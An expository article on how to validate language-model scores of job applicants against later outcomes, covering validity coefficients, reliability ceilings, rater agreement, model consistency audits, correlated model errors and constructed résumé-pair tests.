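# Validating language model judgments of people against real outcomes

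## Scores, outcomes and the validity coefficient

Employers, recruitment platforms and some universities now use language models to rate people from documents such as résumés and interview transcripts. The ratings are then used to decide who gets an interview, a job or a place on a programme. Validating the ratings means checking whether they are related to what those people go on to do. Psychologists have asked the same question about tests, interviews and references for about a century, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

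*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that more than half of US firms, and 94% to 98% of Fortune 500 companies, use some AI-based tool in recruitment. These figures cover all AI tools, so the share using language models is presumably lower. According to The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026), AI filters reject the vast majority of applications. Hiring is the main use but not the only one. The tool in *Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026) scored every applicant to an undergraduate research programme on passion, clarity of purpose and resilience, and the programme's coordinator then drew up the shortlist.

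### From an interview to a decision

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied applicants for a junior web engineering job that required React, JavaScript and CSS. The recruitment platform micro1 advertised the job and invited 25,536 applicants to an interview with its software. About a quarter of them completed it.

The software asked about each skill, followed up on the answers for 30 to 40 minutes and set a short coding task. A language model then used the transcript and code to grade the applicant on each skill as Not Familiar, Junior, Mid-level or Senior, and the platform's report added an overall score from 0 to 100. The platform recommended applicants who had at least Mid-level grades on all three tools and on soft skills, two years of relevant experience, and at least 70% on an automatic proctoring check. Only 287 people met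 these criteria. A recruiter looked at the résumés, reports and pass labels and picked 35 people for an interview with a hiring manager. The recruiter was free to ignore the pass label but focused on applicants who had it. The hiring manager did not see the reports and passed or failed each person.

A model's scores and its yes/no recommendations can disagree. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had four language models judge 210 artificial résumés in six ways, including a shortlist-or-reject answer, a score from 0 to 100 and a choice between two candidates. For one backend software engineer, the average score from the model MiniMax-M3 fell from 72.0 to 59.5 after the researchers deleted three required qualifications, but the model still recommended shortlisting the weakened résumé every time. The score that best separated a model's own "shortlist" answers from its "reject"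 answers also ranged from 53 to 73 across the four models. A score of 60 therefore does not mean the same thing from every model, and evidence about a model's scores does not automatically apply to its yes/no recommendations.

### Trained scorers and prompted models

As far as Aka and colleagues could describe micro1's proprietary system, its ratings come from a prompted model, which is a general-purpose language model that receives scoring instructions in words and is not fitted to ratings or outcomes. The instructions can be very short. *Towards Smarter Hiring* (2025) used a single prompt that told the models to score interview transcripts on each criterion from 0 (no competence) to 5 (exceptional competence). Developers sometimes add a few scored examples to the prompt, as the undergraduate programme's developers did. The examples influence the model's answers without changing its parameters.

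Developers build a trained scorer from people whose ratings or outcomes they already know. Data scientists call these known values labels (Campion and Campion, 2023, *Machine learning applications to personnel selection*). Software finds the weighting of text features that best reproduces the labels, and the developers apply that weighting to new people. For example, the commercial tool that Avery and colleagues tested transcribes the applicant's recorded answers, and RoBERTa, an older kind of language model, converts the transcript into numerical features. A second model converts those features into a score from 0 to 5. The vendor fitted this second model to more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three expert evaluators.

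A trained scorer learns to predict its labels, which might be sales figures, supervisors' appraisals or recruiters' ratings. If they are recruiters' ratings, it also learns the recruiters' mistakes. Its developers can measure its accuracy before anyone uses it by leaving some of the labelled people out of training and then scoring them. A prompted model needs no labels, which is much of its appeal to a small employer, but nobody has evidence of its accuracy for a given job until someone collects it. Rewording the prompt can also change the scores, so strictly speaking a validation study of a prompted model covers the model and the prompt together.

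### What counts as an outcome, and what counts as prediction

A score is the number or rank that a model or a human rater gives a person. Psychologists call it the predictor. An outcome is a later event in the person's life, or a later record about them, that researchers use to test the score. Psychologists call it the criterion. The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection* (2003) gives performance appraisals and peer reviews as examples of outcomes. It condenses an earlier edition of the profession's main guidelines, the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology. The American Psychological Association approved the current fifth edition of those guidelines as an official statement in 2018.

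Researchers outside psychology use "criterion validity" more loosely. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) uses it to mean how well a model chooses between two résumés when one has been constructed to show better qualifications. This is a useful test of whether a model can recognise qualifications, but the candidates are fictional, so they have no outcomes.

The usual measure of the link between scores and outcomes is their correlation, r, which in this setting is called the validity coefficient. Each person has two numbers, which are how many standard deviations (the standard unit of spread) their score is above or below the average score, and the same for their outcome. r is the average, across people, of the product of these two numbers. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.

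A correlation between a model's scores and recruiters' scores of the same people measures agreement, which is different from the validity coefficient. Aka and colleagues hired an independent senior developer to re-code 60 of the interview transcripts, and the developer matched the language model on 96.1% of 180 judgments about whether a candidate had shown any proficiency in a skill. This is good evidence that the model uses its lowest grade correctly, but not evidence of how well the candidates would do the job. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) lists reasons why agreement with people is not the same as being right: recruiters disagree with each other, employers leave their criteria vague, and past judgments may carry past inequities.

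Even strong agreement with human raters leaves a model's predictive validity very uncertain. Suppose a model's scores correlate a = .80 with recruiters' scores, and the recruiters' scores correlate b = .20 with job performance. The model's correlation with performance must then lie within ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)), or between about −.43 and .75. Only data on performance can show whether the model predicts it much better than the recruiters do or tends to give higher scores to worse performers.

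Researchers collect such data in two main ways. A concurrent study gathers scores and outcomes at about the same time, usually from current employees. For example, staff take the interview this month, and researchers compare their scores with their latest appraisals. A predictive study scores people first and collects outcomes later, as Avery and colleagues did when they looked up applicants' LinkedIn profiles about a year after the applications. Concurrent studies are faster and cheaper, but current employees already know the job and aren't competing for it, so they may answer differently from applicants. Predictive studies test the people the score is meant for, but they require a long wait and very often have outcomes only for the applicants who were hired, which tends to shrink the correlation (range restriction).

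Researchers can also have a new model score old applications and compare the scores with existing records. This resembles a predictive study as long as the model has no information from after the application. Zhao and Wei list scoring with future information among the failures an evaluation should guard against.

### Reading a coefficient

Validity coefficients are small numbers, and newcomers tend to read too much or too little into them. If the relationship between score and outcome is linear, people who score one standard deviation above average will be, on average, r standard deviations above average on the outcome, where r is the validity coefficient. At r = .30, people who score well above most of the group tend to perform only modestly above average.

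Another reading divides everyone at the middle. Take the people who score above the median, and ask what share of them also turn out above the median on the outcome. If both variables follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, the answer is

share = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. The reasoning is geometric. Measure score and outcome in standard deviations from their averages. The outcome is then r times the score plus √(1 − r²) times an independent normal variable that stands for everything else. Plot the score against that independent variable and the people form a round cloud, equally dense in every direction. Those above the median on both score and outcome fill a wedge of that cloud with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r). Dividing by the full circle, 2π, gives their share of all people, and doubling it gives their share of the above-median scorers, who are half of the total.

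The share is 50% at r = 0, 56% at r = .20 and 63% at r = .40. Karl Wuensch's teaching note *CL* (2015), which credits the formula to the psychologist William Dunlap, illustrates the 63% figure with Karl Pearson's 1896 data on the heights of fathers and sons, which correlated at .40. If a father is taller than average, there is a 63% chance that his son is too. The percentage is also the probability that two randomly chosen people come in the same order on both variables (Liu, Carlson and Kelley, 2019). So at r = .20, a manager who always prefers the higher-scoring of two random applicants will pick the better performer 56% of the time.

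Whether that is useful depends on the number of decisions and on the alternatives. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, call r = .30 large and potentially powerful, and regard values of .40 or more as probable overestimates that seldom hold up in a large sample or a replication. Established hiring methods have similar correlations. In an article published by SIOP, Patrick Gavan O'Shea and Adrienne Fox Luscombe report an average of .42 for structured interviews, the strongest method on their list, after disputed statistical corrections. A vendor who advertises .60 for an interview-scoring model is claiming a higher figure than any on that list, and a buyer should ask how many people it is based on.

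### How many people a study needs

A correlation from a small sample can be far from the true value. The standard way to estimate how far is to convert the correlation, r, to Ronald Fisher's z, which equals ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). Sampling errors are lopsided for correlations near 1 or −1, and the conversion makes them roughly symmetric. The standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of people, whatever the true correlation.

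If a study of 80 people finds r = .30, the corresponding z is .310, with a standard error of 1/√77, or .114. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from .086 to .533, which converts back to correlations of about .09 to .49. In terms of the median split, the study is compatible with a score that is right anywhere from 53% to 66% of the time, so the tool could be nearly worthless or outstanding. Four times as many people would roughly halve the width of the interval.

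Researchers can use the same arithmetic to work out how many people to recruit. By convention they aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (on a two-sided test at the 5% level) if the true correlation is as large as they expect. The number needed is ((1.96 + 0.84)/z)² + 3. For an expected r of .20, z is .203 and they need about 194 people.

| Correlation | Above-median scorers with above-median outcomes | 95% interval from 80 people | People needed for 80% power |
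|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | 53% | −.12 to .31 | 783 |
| .20 | 56% | −.02 to .40 | 194 |
| .30 | 60% | .09 to .49 | 85 |
| .40 | 63% | .20 to .57 | 47 |

Small studies also bias the published evidence, because vendors and journals prefer to publish significant results. With 80 people, a correlation has to exceed about .22 to be significant, so if the true value is .20, every significant result is an overestimate.

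The n in these formulas counts people who have both a score and an outcome. More than 34,000 people applied for the web-engineer vacancy, but among those who took the software interview, only the 35 finalists had a hiring manager's decision to compare with their scores. A correlation of .30 among 35 people has a 95% confidence interval from −.04 to .58.

### Reliability sets a ceiling

Reliability is how closely repeated or parallel measurements of the same people match each other. Random error in the score or the outcome measure moves the correlation between them towards zero. On average, the observed correlation equals the correlation between error-free measures multiplied by √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome). *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives an example in which the score has a reliability of .40 and the outcome is measured perfectly, so the highest correlation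 a study could observe is √.40, or about .63.

Human raters are far from perfectly reliable. When Avery and colleagues had four professional recruiters each score the same 100 candidates, the recruiters' scores correlated .66 with one another, which the researchers consider high agreement. If .66 is the reliability of one recruiter's score, that score can correlate at most about .81 with any outcome.

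The obvious check for a language model is to run the same prompt on the same text again. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls this the counterpart of testing a person twice, and it recommends a separate check with prompts that mean the same but use different words. It also warns that researchers still need to repeat runs at a temperature of zero, the setting that controls randomness in the model's output. Roy and colleagues scored each résumé 20 times at temperature zero. In a separate test, they put different surnames on otherwise identical résumés. They found no overall effect of the type of surname, but after the fact they picked out cases in which the scores diverged sharply. In one case, a model gave scores of 55 and 78 to two copies of a résumé that differed only in the surname.

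Re-scoring one transcript doesn't capture variation in the candidate's performance, which is a larger source of error. Someone who interviews badly on Monday may do well on Thursday, and only a second interview would show this. Consistent scores also aren't necessarily valid. A program that counted the words in each transcript would give the same score every time, even if word count didn't predict the outcome.

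### Yes/no outcomes

Many outcomes in hiring have only two values, such as passed or failed, stayed or left, and found a job or did not. Researchers can code such an outcome as 1 or 0 and compute r as before, which gives a point-biserial correlation. Its size depends on how common the outcome is, so it is hard to compare between studies. Suppose a score correlates .30 with performance, both normally distributed, and the employer records only whether each person is in the top half. The score's correlation with that record will be about .24. If the employer records only who is in the top tenth, it drops to about .18, although the score's correlation with performance is still .30.

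The area under the curve, or AUC, avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the good outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so .50 is chance and 1.00 is perfect separation. The curve plots the share of successful people accepted against the share of unsuccessful people accepted at every possible cut-off. Because the AUC averages over all cut-offs, it does not measure how well any one of them performs. For that, Campion and Campion describe precision, the share of accepted candidates who succeed, and recall, the share of all potential successes whom the employer accepts. Recall is hard to measure because it requires knowing how the rejected candidates would have done.

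### What a score adds

An employer considering a scoring tool usually already has a résumé, an application form and perhaps a test score for each applicant. Incremental validity is how much a new score improves prediction beyond the information the decision-maker already has, and it can be very different from the score's validity coefficient. Say an existing test correlates .40 with performance and a new interview score correlates .30. If the two are uncorrelated, the best weighted combination of them correlates .50 with performance. If they correlate .75 with each other, the best combination correlates .40, the same as the old test alone, so the new score adds nothing.

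Aka and colleagues estimated incremental validity from micro1's records of 4,372 candidates for 183 roles who had been through both the software interview and a final interview with a person. On half of the records, they fitted two statistical models to predict who passed the final interview. One used conventional information, including a keyword-based résumé score, seniority, type of role and country, and the other added the language model's skill ratings. On the other half, the ratings raised the AUC from .616 to .794 for junior candidates and from .776 to .857 for everyone else. About 10% of the juniors passed. At that pass rate, and if the predictions are normally distributed with equal spread among those who passed and those who failed, the junior figures correspond to point-biserial correlations of roughly .12 and .33.

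That is a big gain, but the baseline was easy to beat. It contained only a keyword match and a few background facts. A real recruiter reads the whole résumé, so the interview ratings would probably have added less to a recruiter's own judgment. All of the candidates had already got past a recruiter, so the figures do not describe the full pool of applicants. Aka and colleagues could not rule out that some hiring managers had heard about the ratings from recruiters, which would make the ratings look more predictive than they were. The outcome was another interview, and they had no data on how well any of these people went on to do the job.

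## Agreement with human raters and with constructed answers

Most studies of language models as judges of people compare the model's scores with scores that people gave to the same résumés, transcripts or pieces of work. These studies have no later outcome to check the scores against, not even a second interview. The main reason is cost. Researchers can pay a few recruiters to rate several hundred documents within weeks, and everyone in the sample gets a rating, including people no employer would hire. Job performance takes months to show, and employers see it only in the people they hire.

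If a firm is content with its recruiter's judgment of applications and only wants to save the recruiter's time, a model that gives the same scores is enough. That agreement doesn't show whether the recruiter's judgment was any good.

### Résumés and interviews

The early results come from models that are now obsolete, so they are mostly of historical interest. In *Human and LLM-based Resume Matching* (Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4's ratings of 736 résumés from real job applications correlated only weakly with human ratings. *Signal or Noise?* (Varshney and Ganuthula, 2025) compared versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini with three recruitment experts, and varied the information the models were given about the employer. GPT's scores shifted a good deal with the type of company and Claude's hardly at all, but every model's scores differed significantly from the experts' in every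 condition. These tests compared average scores, so a model that scored everyone ten points lower than the experts would fail even if it ranked the candidates in exactly the same order.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, report correlations, which do depend on how the pairs are ranked. They took 60 résumés and 30 job descriptions from general IT, web development, and consulting and finance, and had 20 models rate the fit of every résumé to every job from 1 to 10. They labelled 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand. Amazon's Nova Pro correlated .73 with the hand labels, and Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, correlated .46. These figures probably overstate how well the models would agree with people in real hiring. Two-thirds of the 1,800 pairs match a résumé from one field with a job in another, and a web developer is obviously a poor fit for a finance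 job. Recruiters mostly choose among people with roughly the right background, where agreement is likely to be lower.

Zhang, Koutsoumpis and colleagues ran a more detailed study of interviews in *Can Large Language Models Assess Personality from Asynchronous Video Interviews?*. They recruited people online to apply for a management traineeship at a fictitious company and got usable recordings from 685 of them. Each person answered eight questions about past behaviour at work, four designed to bring out extraversion and four conscientiousness. Four trained raters watched the videos and scored both traits. Two professional recruiters also scored each person on four job-related competences, such as persuasiveness, and on overall interview performance. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long superseded, then gave the same ratings from transcripts. For comparison, the researchers also trained a scoring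 model on their own data.

GPT-4 did better than the trained scorer on extraversion, with an R² (a measure of how closely its ratings reproduced the raters' scores) of .53 against .36. It did worse on conscientiousness, with .11 against .23. Both language models had an R² below zero against the recruiters' ratings, the closest measure in the study to a hiring decision, on every competence and on overall interview performance.

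A negative R² means that giving everyone the recruiters' average score would have produced smaller errors than the model did. That is a bad result, but it does not mean that the model's ranking had nothing in common with the recruiters'. Suppose the model's ratings correlate r with the human ratings, have k times their spread, and are on average d human standard deviations too high or too low. Then

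R² = 2rk − k² − d²

If a model's ratings have the same average and spread as the recruiters', its R² is 2r − 1, which is negative for any correlation below .50. R² would also be negative for a model that ranked applicants exactly as the recruiters did but rated everyone more than one standard deviation too generously, though this error would not matter to an employer who uses only the ranking. R² can never exceed r², so GPT-4's R² of .53 on extraversion implies a correlation of at least .73.

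Zhang and colleagues also gave the participants a personality questionnaire. When they used the participants' own answers as the benchmark, GPT-4's R² dropped from .53 to .18 for extraversion and fell below zero for conscientiousness. The trained scorer, which they refitted to the questionnaire answers, also did much worse. The raters and the models had based their ratings on the same eight interview answers, whereas the participants drew on everything they knew about themselves. Some of the agreement between a model and a human rater therefore comes from seeing the same evidence. An applicant who gives a misleading impression in an interview can push both ratings in the same direction without lowering the agreement between them.

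### Finished work

Newer models have done better, at least when they judge work rather than applicants. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *From Text to Insight*, had five models (GPT-4, GPT-5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek v3) and a group of human raters evaluate 744 pieces of knowledge-based written work, and compared both with the consensus of an outside panel of experts. The highest correlation between a model and the experts was .62, and the human raters' pooled scores correlated .50 with the experts.

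A 2024 preprint of the same study covered only GPT-4 and found its ratings comparable to human ratings and more consistent. However, they were prone to the halo effect, in which a general impression influences the ratings of specific qualities. In the 2026 version, GPT-4 is still prone to this effect, but the newer models show very little of it.

This is better evidence than agreement with a recruiter. The experts were separate from the raters the models were compared with, so a model could outperform those raters, which is impossible when the raters are the benchmark. The experts also judged finished work, which is close to what employers mean by performance. But .62 is the highest of several correlations, and picking the highest tends to overstate the agreement. The models also graded existing reports, while an interview score is a forecast of work the applicant hasn't done yet, and a model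 that grades reports well may be poor at predicting who will write good ones.

### Why agreement depends on the number of raters

Agreement figures from different studies are hard to compare, because human ratings contain error and averaging several raters removes some of it. If one rater's scores have reliability ρ, the average of n raters has reliability

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which psychologists call the Spearman–Brown formula. Even a perfectly consistent model will not, on average, correlate with the raters' average more than the square root of this number.

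In Zhang and colleagues' study, the average of two recruiters' ratings had a reliability of .56, which implies a reliability of .39 for a single recruiter. Avery and colleagues' recruiters were more consistent, with a reliability of .66.

| Raters averaged | Highest expected agreement if one rater's reliability is .39 | Highest expected agreement if it is .66 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .62 | .81 |
| 2 | .75 | .89 |
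| 4 | .85 | .94 |
| 8 | .91 | .97 |

Two vendors could be selling equally good models even if one reports agreement of .62 with a single recruiter and the other reports .75 with the average of two. A low figure may come from flaws in the recruiters' ratings rather than in the model. This partly explains the negative results against the recruiters, though a ceiling of .75 is easily high enough to allow a positive R².

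The same ceiling limits how well a recruiter's scores can predict any outcome, and outcome measures such as supervisors' appraisals are also unreliable. So a model may agree only moderately with a recruiter because the model is the better judge, and we can't tell from the agreement figure which of them is at fault.

### From agreement to prediction

In the earlier example, a model's scores correlate a = .80 with recruiters' scores, which correlate b = .20 with job performance. The model's correlation with performance, c, can be anywhere from −.43 to .75, the range given by ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

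The formula has a geometric explanation. Once the average is subtracted, a set of scores is an arrow in a space with one dimension for each person, and the correlation between two sets of scores is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The model's scores correlate .80 with the recruiters' scores, so those two arrows are 36.9° apart. Performance correlates .20 with the recruiters' scores, so its arrow is 78.5° from theirs. If the model's arrow and the performance arrow lie in the same direction from the recruiters' arrow, they are 41.6° apart, which is a correlation of .75. If they lie in opposite directions from it, they are 115.3° apart, which is a correlation of −.43.

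Real cases fall in a much narrower range, and rewriting the formula shows why:

c = ab + p√((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Here p is the partial correlation between the model's scores and performance, which is the correlation that remains after removing from both everything that the recruiters' scores can account for. With the numbers above, c = .16 + .59p. For c to reach .75, p has to be 1, which means that every departure of the model from the recruiters corrects a recruiter's mistake in exactly the right proportion. For c to fall to −.43, p has to be −1, which means that every departure makes the prediction worse.

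Neither is plausible. Some of the model's departures are random, because its ratings change from one run to the next, and random variation doesn't predict performance. Much of what the recruiters miss about performance, such as which manager the person ends up with, also can't be learned from a transcript. If p lies between −.10 and .30, the model's correlation with performance lies between .10 and .34, which ranges from nearly useless to respectable. If the model only imitates the recruiters imperfectly, p is about 0 and c is about .16, slightly worse than the recruiters. But in one follow-up of job applicants, the model's scores predicted what happened to them better than the human raters' scores did.

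Strong agreement guarantees that a model has some validity only if a² + b² is greater than 1, which puts the lower end of the range above zero. Even at b = .42, O'Shea and Luscombe's average for structured interviews, agreement would have to exceed .91. The expected ceiling on agreement with a single recruiter whose reliability is .66 is .81, so a comparison with one recruiter will not establish that the model has any validity.

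### Whether models agree with themselves

Researchers can easily measure the random part of a model's scores by repeating the rating. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate the same transcripts twice. They also had 145 participants take the interview again 7 to 24 months later, which captures changes in the candidate as well as in the model. GPT-4 was more consistent than GPT-3.5, but both were well below the reliability that psychologists recommend for hiring decisions.

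*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) covers more recent models. In March 2026 its researchers took ten sample answers to common behavioural interview questions, such as one about a past failure, from a popular collection of interview advice. They told nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to act as an interviewer at Google, Meta or Amazon and rate each answer on a five-point scale from No Hire to Strong Hire. They repeated each rating 10 to 50 times, with the temperature at zero or the lowest setting the model allowed, for 4,600 ratings in total.

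The models used little of the five-point scale. "Leaning Hire" made up 77.2% of the ratings, "Leaning No Hire" 14.0%, "Hire" 8.4% and "Strong Hire" 0.4%. No model answered "No Hire". The effective number of categories, exp(−Σ q ln q), where q is the share of ratings in each category, was 2.03. It equals 5 if a rater uses all five categories equally often and 1 if every rating is the same.

The models' repeatability, measured with an intraclass correlation, ranged from .16 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to .85 for GPT-5.4 Pro. The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between answers rather than between repeated ratings of one answer. Only GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reached .75, a common threshold for good reliability. A score with a reliability of .16 would on average correlate at most .40 with any outcome, even a perfectly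 measured one.

The nine models also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was .52, and researchers who use it usually want at least .67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. GPT-5.4 Pro always rated the answers about conflict and tough feedback "Leaning No Hire", while GPT-5.4 mini always rated the same answers "Leaning Hire". An employer that switched from one model to the other could unintentionally change its pass rate.

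The audit is too small to support all of these conclusions. It used ten answers, one for each question, all from a collection of model answers. If they were of similar quality, then giving most of them the same rating was correct, and the audit cannot show whether the scale collapsed or was accurate. The intraclass correlation is also low whenever the answers barely differ, even if the model is fairly stable. GPT-5.4 mini scored only .34, but even in its worst run it repeated its rating exactly in 60% of cases. The paper also reports that identical answers got very different ratings depending on the type of question, but each question had its own answer, so the gap may reflect a difference in quality. With ten answers, a rank correlation such as the .31 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro has a 95% interval from roughly −.4 to .8.

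Other evidence does support the finding about the scale. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, found that language models almost never gave low ratings to chief executives and rated job applications leniently. The ratings spread out more when the models rated several people together. This suggests that employers could easily get more varied ratings by having the model compare a batch of applicants instead of scoring them one at a time.

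### When several models agree

Asking three models and trusting the answer when they agree helps an employer only if the models make different mistakes. When Kim and colleagues subtracted their hand labels from each model's ratings, the errors of two models correlated about .65 on average. The models closest to the human ratings had the most similar errors. For two models that were each one standard deviation closer than average to the human ratings, the regression implies a correlation of about .74. Whether the two models came from the same company made little difference.

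If the errors of every pair of models correlate at e, averaging m equally accurate models leaves a share e + (1 − e)/m of a single model's error variance. With e = .65, averaging five models leaves 72% of the variance, which makes the typical error 15% smaller, compared with 55% smaller if the errors were independent. Adding more models would hardly help, because the share can't fall below 65%.

The .65 correlation is probably too high, because it includes mistakes in the hand labels. If the labeller gives a 4 to a résumé that deserves a 7, every model that gets it right appears to make the same error of three points. If two models and the labeller all make independent errors of the same size, the two models' apparent errors will correlate .50. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that ratings of fit are subjective.

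Their other data do not have this problem. They compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options and a known correct answer. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. On another set of questions, most with ten options, the rate among 349 models was 42%, against 13% by chance. So models share mistakes, and their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

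Shared mistakes also affect applicants. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if each firm had picked a quarter of them independently at random. Some of the applicants who got no interviews were presumably poor fits, so not all of these rejections were mistakes.

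This result is compatible with the audit, in which models disagreed about interview answers. The résumés ranged from obviously suitable to obviously unsuitable, while the interview answers were all similar, and models can agree on large differences while disagreeing on small ones. In a competitive vacancy, the employer mostly needs help telling similar candidates apart.

### Pairs with a known better candidate

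Human ratings are an imperfect benchmark, so some researchers construct cases in which they know the right answer. For *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Jane Castleman and four colleagues at Princeton University collected 186 public job descriptions and had language models split each one into required and preferred qualifications. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote basic résumés that met exactly the requirements. The researchers made weaker candidates by removing one to three required qualifications at random, and stronger ones by adding one to three preferred qualifications. One candidate in each pair therefore had all of the other's qualifications and at least one more.

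Nine models chose between the two résumés in each pair or declined to choose. Castleman and colleagues define a model's "criterion validity" as the share of pairs in which it picked the stronger candidate. Declining counts as a failure, and choosing at random would score .50.

They also tested pairs of equally qualified candidates, where the right response was to decline to choose between them. One résumé in each pair was a reworded copy of the other, and each carried a different signal of race and gender, such as a name or an award from a professional association for a particular racial or gender group.

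| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart | Declined to choose between equals (software engineering) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .87 / .93 | .97 / .99 | .99 / .99 | .95 |
| GPT-5 | .83 / .90 | .93 / .98 | .98 / .99 | .98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .82 / .88 | .94 / .96 | .98 / .98 | .99 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | .73 / .84 | .90 / .96 | .95 / .99 | .75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | .74 / .82 | .93 / .97 | .96 / .99 | .37 |
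| DeepSeek 3.1 | .66 / .73 | .84 / .93 | .91 / .95 | .90 |
| GPT-4o mini | .50 / .59 | .74 / .90 | .86 / .97 | .72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .64 / .67 | .74 / .77 | .73 / .81 | .18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .44 / .50 | .66 / .77 | .76 / .88 | .96 |

Where a cell has two figures, the first is for résumés that Claude wrote and the second is for résumés that Gemini wrote. All nine models date from 2024 and 2025. Larger and newer models generally did better, so current ones would probably score higher.

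For eight of the nine models, at least 84% of the errors were refusals to choose, so the scores make the models look worse than they are. On pairs one qualification apart, Llama 3.3 70B scored no better than chance, but over all the pairs it was right about 97% of the time when it made a choice. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on pairs one qualification apart but is much less trustworthy, since it was right only about 80% of the time when it chose. An employer who has a person review the undecided cases should prefer the more cautious Llama 3.3 70B.

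On the equal pairs, most models chose a candidate more than 10% of the time and sometimes gave false reasons, such as better formatting when the formatting was much the same. When the researchers forced a choice, the models tended to pick White men least often, and they favoured women over men and Black candidates over White ones. GPT-5 showed almost no difference, and for a German-speaking sales role the pattern was weaker or reversed. The preference for women and Black candidates is the opposite of what some earlier studies found, and Castleman and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected when trying to remove bias. When one candidate was better qualified, the models' mistakes favoured each group about equally often. The group differences therefore arise when candidates are nearly equal, which is probably common in a large applicant pool.

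One obvious worry is that the résumés are artificial. The researchers read 80 of the pairs and removed four with errors. Dropping these and filtering out trivial edits changed no model's score by more than .03. When they repeated the test with real résumés from a Reddit forum, scores fell by .09 on average, mostly because the models declined more often. The models' ranking changed little.

A high score on this test shows that a model can compare a résumé with a job description and notice what is missing. This is useful to know because MiniMax-M3 kept recommending a résumé after Roy and colleagues had removed three required qualifications from it. But a simple program with an accurate list of each candidate's qualifications could get a perfect score by counting how many of the employer's requirements each candidate met. Its choices would predict job performance only if the employer's requirements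 did.

The test also leaves out the hardest part of screening, because real applicants rarely come in pairs where one has everything the other has and more. One might have a degree and the other three more years of experience, and the recruiter has to decide which matters more. A model could score 1.00 on the constructed pairs and still weigh degrees against experience badly every time.

Castleman and colleagues describe their test as a necessary but not sufficient condition for validity. It is necessary only if every listed qualification is relevant to the job, which their definitions assume. If an employer asks for a degree that makes no difference to performance, a scorer fitted to performance data would learn to ignore the degree and would fail on the pairs that differ only in that respect.

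## Choosing an outcome and keeping it uncontaminated

To find out whether the qualifications it asks for make any difference, an employer has to record a later outcome and compare it with the scores. By the middle of the twentieth century, psychologists had produced hundreds of predictive validity studies, but they had taken much more care over the tests than over the outcomes, according to the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991).

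### The outcomes in use

The table runs from the outcome nearest the hiring decision to the one furthest from it.

| Outcome | Who has one | What it leaves out | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter's choice | All applicants | Everything after the application | The recruiter's workload and habits |
| Interview invitation | All applicants | How the person works | The manager's tastes, the number of interview slots |
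| Job offer | People interviewed | How the person works | The other finalists, the hiring budget |
| Retention | People hired | The quality of the work | Pay, the local job market, offers from rivals |
| Supervisor's rating | Employees who stay until the appraisal | Work the supervisor doesn't see | Liking, leniency, office politics |
| Measured output | Employees with countable results | Teamwork, and often quality | Sales territory, equipment, AI tools |
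| Later career | Applicants whom researchers can trace | Good work that brings no new job or title | The economy, contacts, getting this job |

Whether an applicant gets a job offer depends on who else applied. An employer with one vacancy turns down the second-best applicant, however good that person is, while a mediocre applicant may get an offer elsewhere because nobody better applied. Researchers who pool applicants across vacancies would count the strong runner-up as a failure and the mediocre applicant as a success. They can instead compare applicants only within each vacancy, but one offer per vacancy gives them very little data.

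Retention is simple to record and hard for a manager to bias. But it is a poor measure of quality, because employers dismiss weak employees and rivals hire away strong ones. A score that identified excellent engineers could correlate negatively with retention. Researchers should at least separate dismissals from resignations and check whether each person is still employed at the same point after starting, such as 12 months, because recent hires have had less time to leave.

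AI tools have made individual work harder to measure. AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals* (2026) describes managers in Singapore who struggle to tell whose thinking is behind the work they appraise and how much of it AI did. This affects supervisors' ratings as well as output counts. If the tools help weak employees more than strong ones, differences in output shrink, and a score that used to predict output will appear to have got worse.

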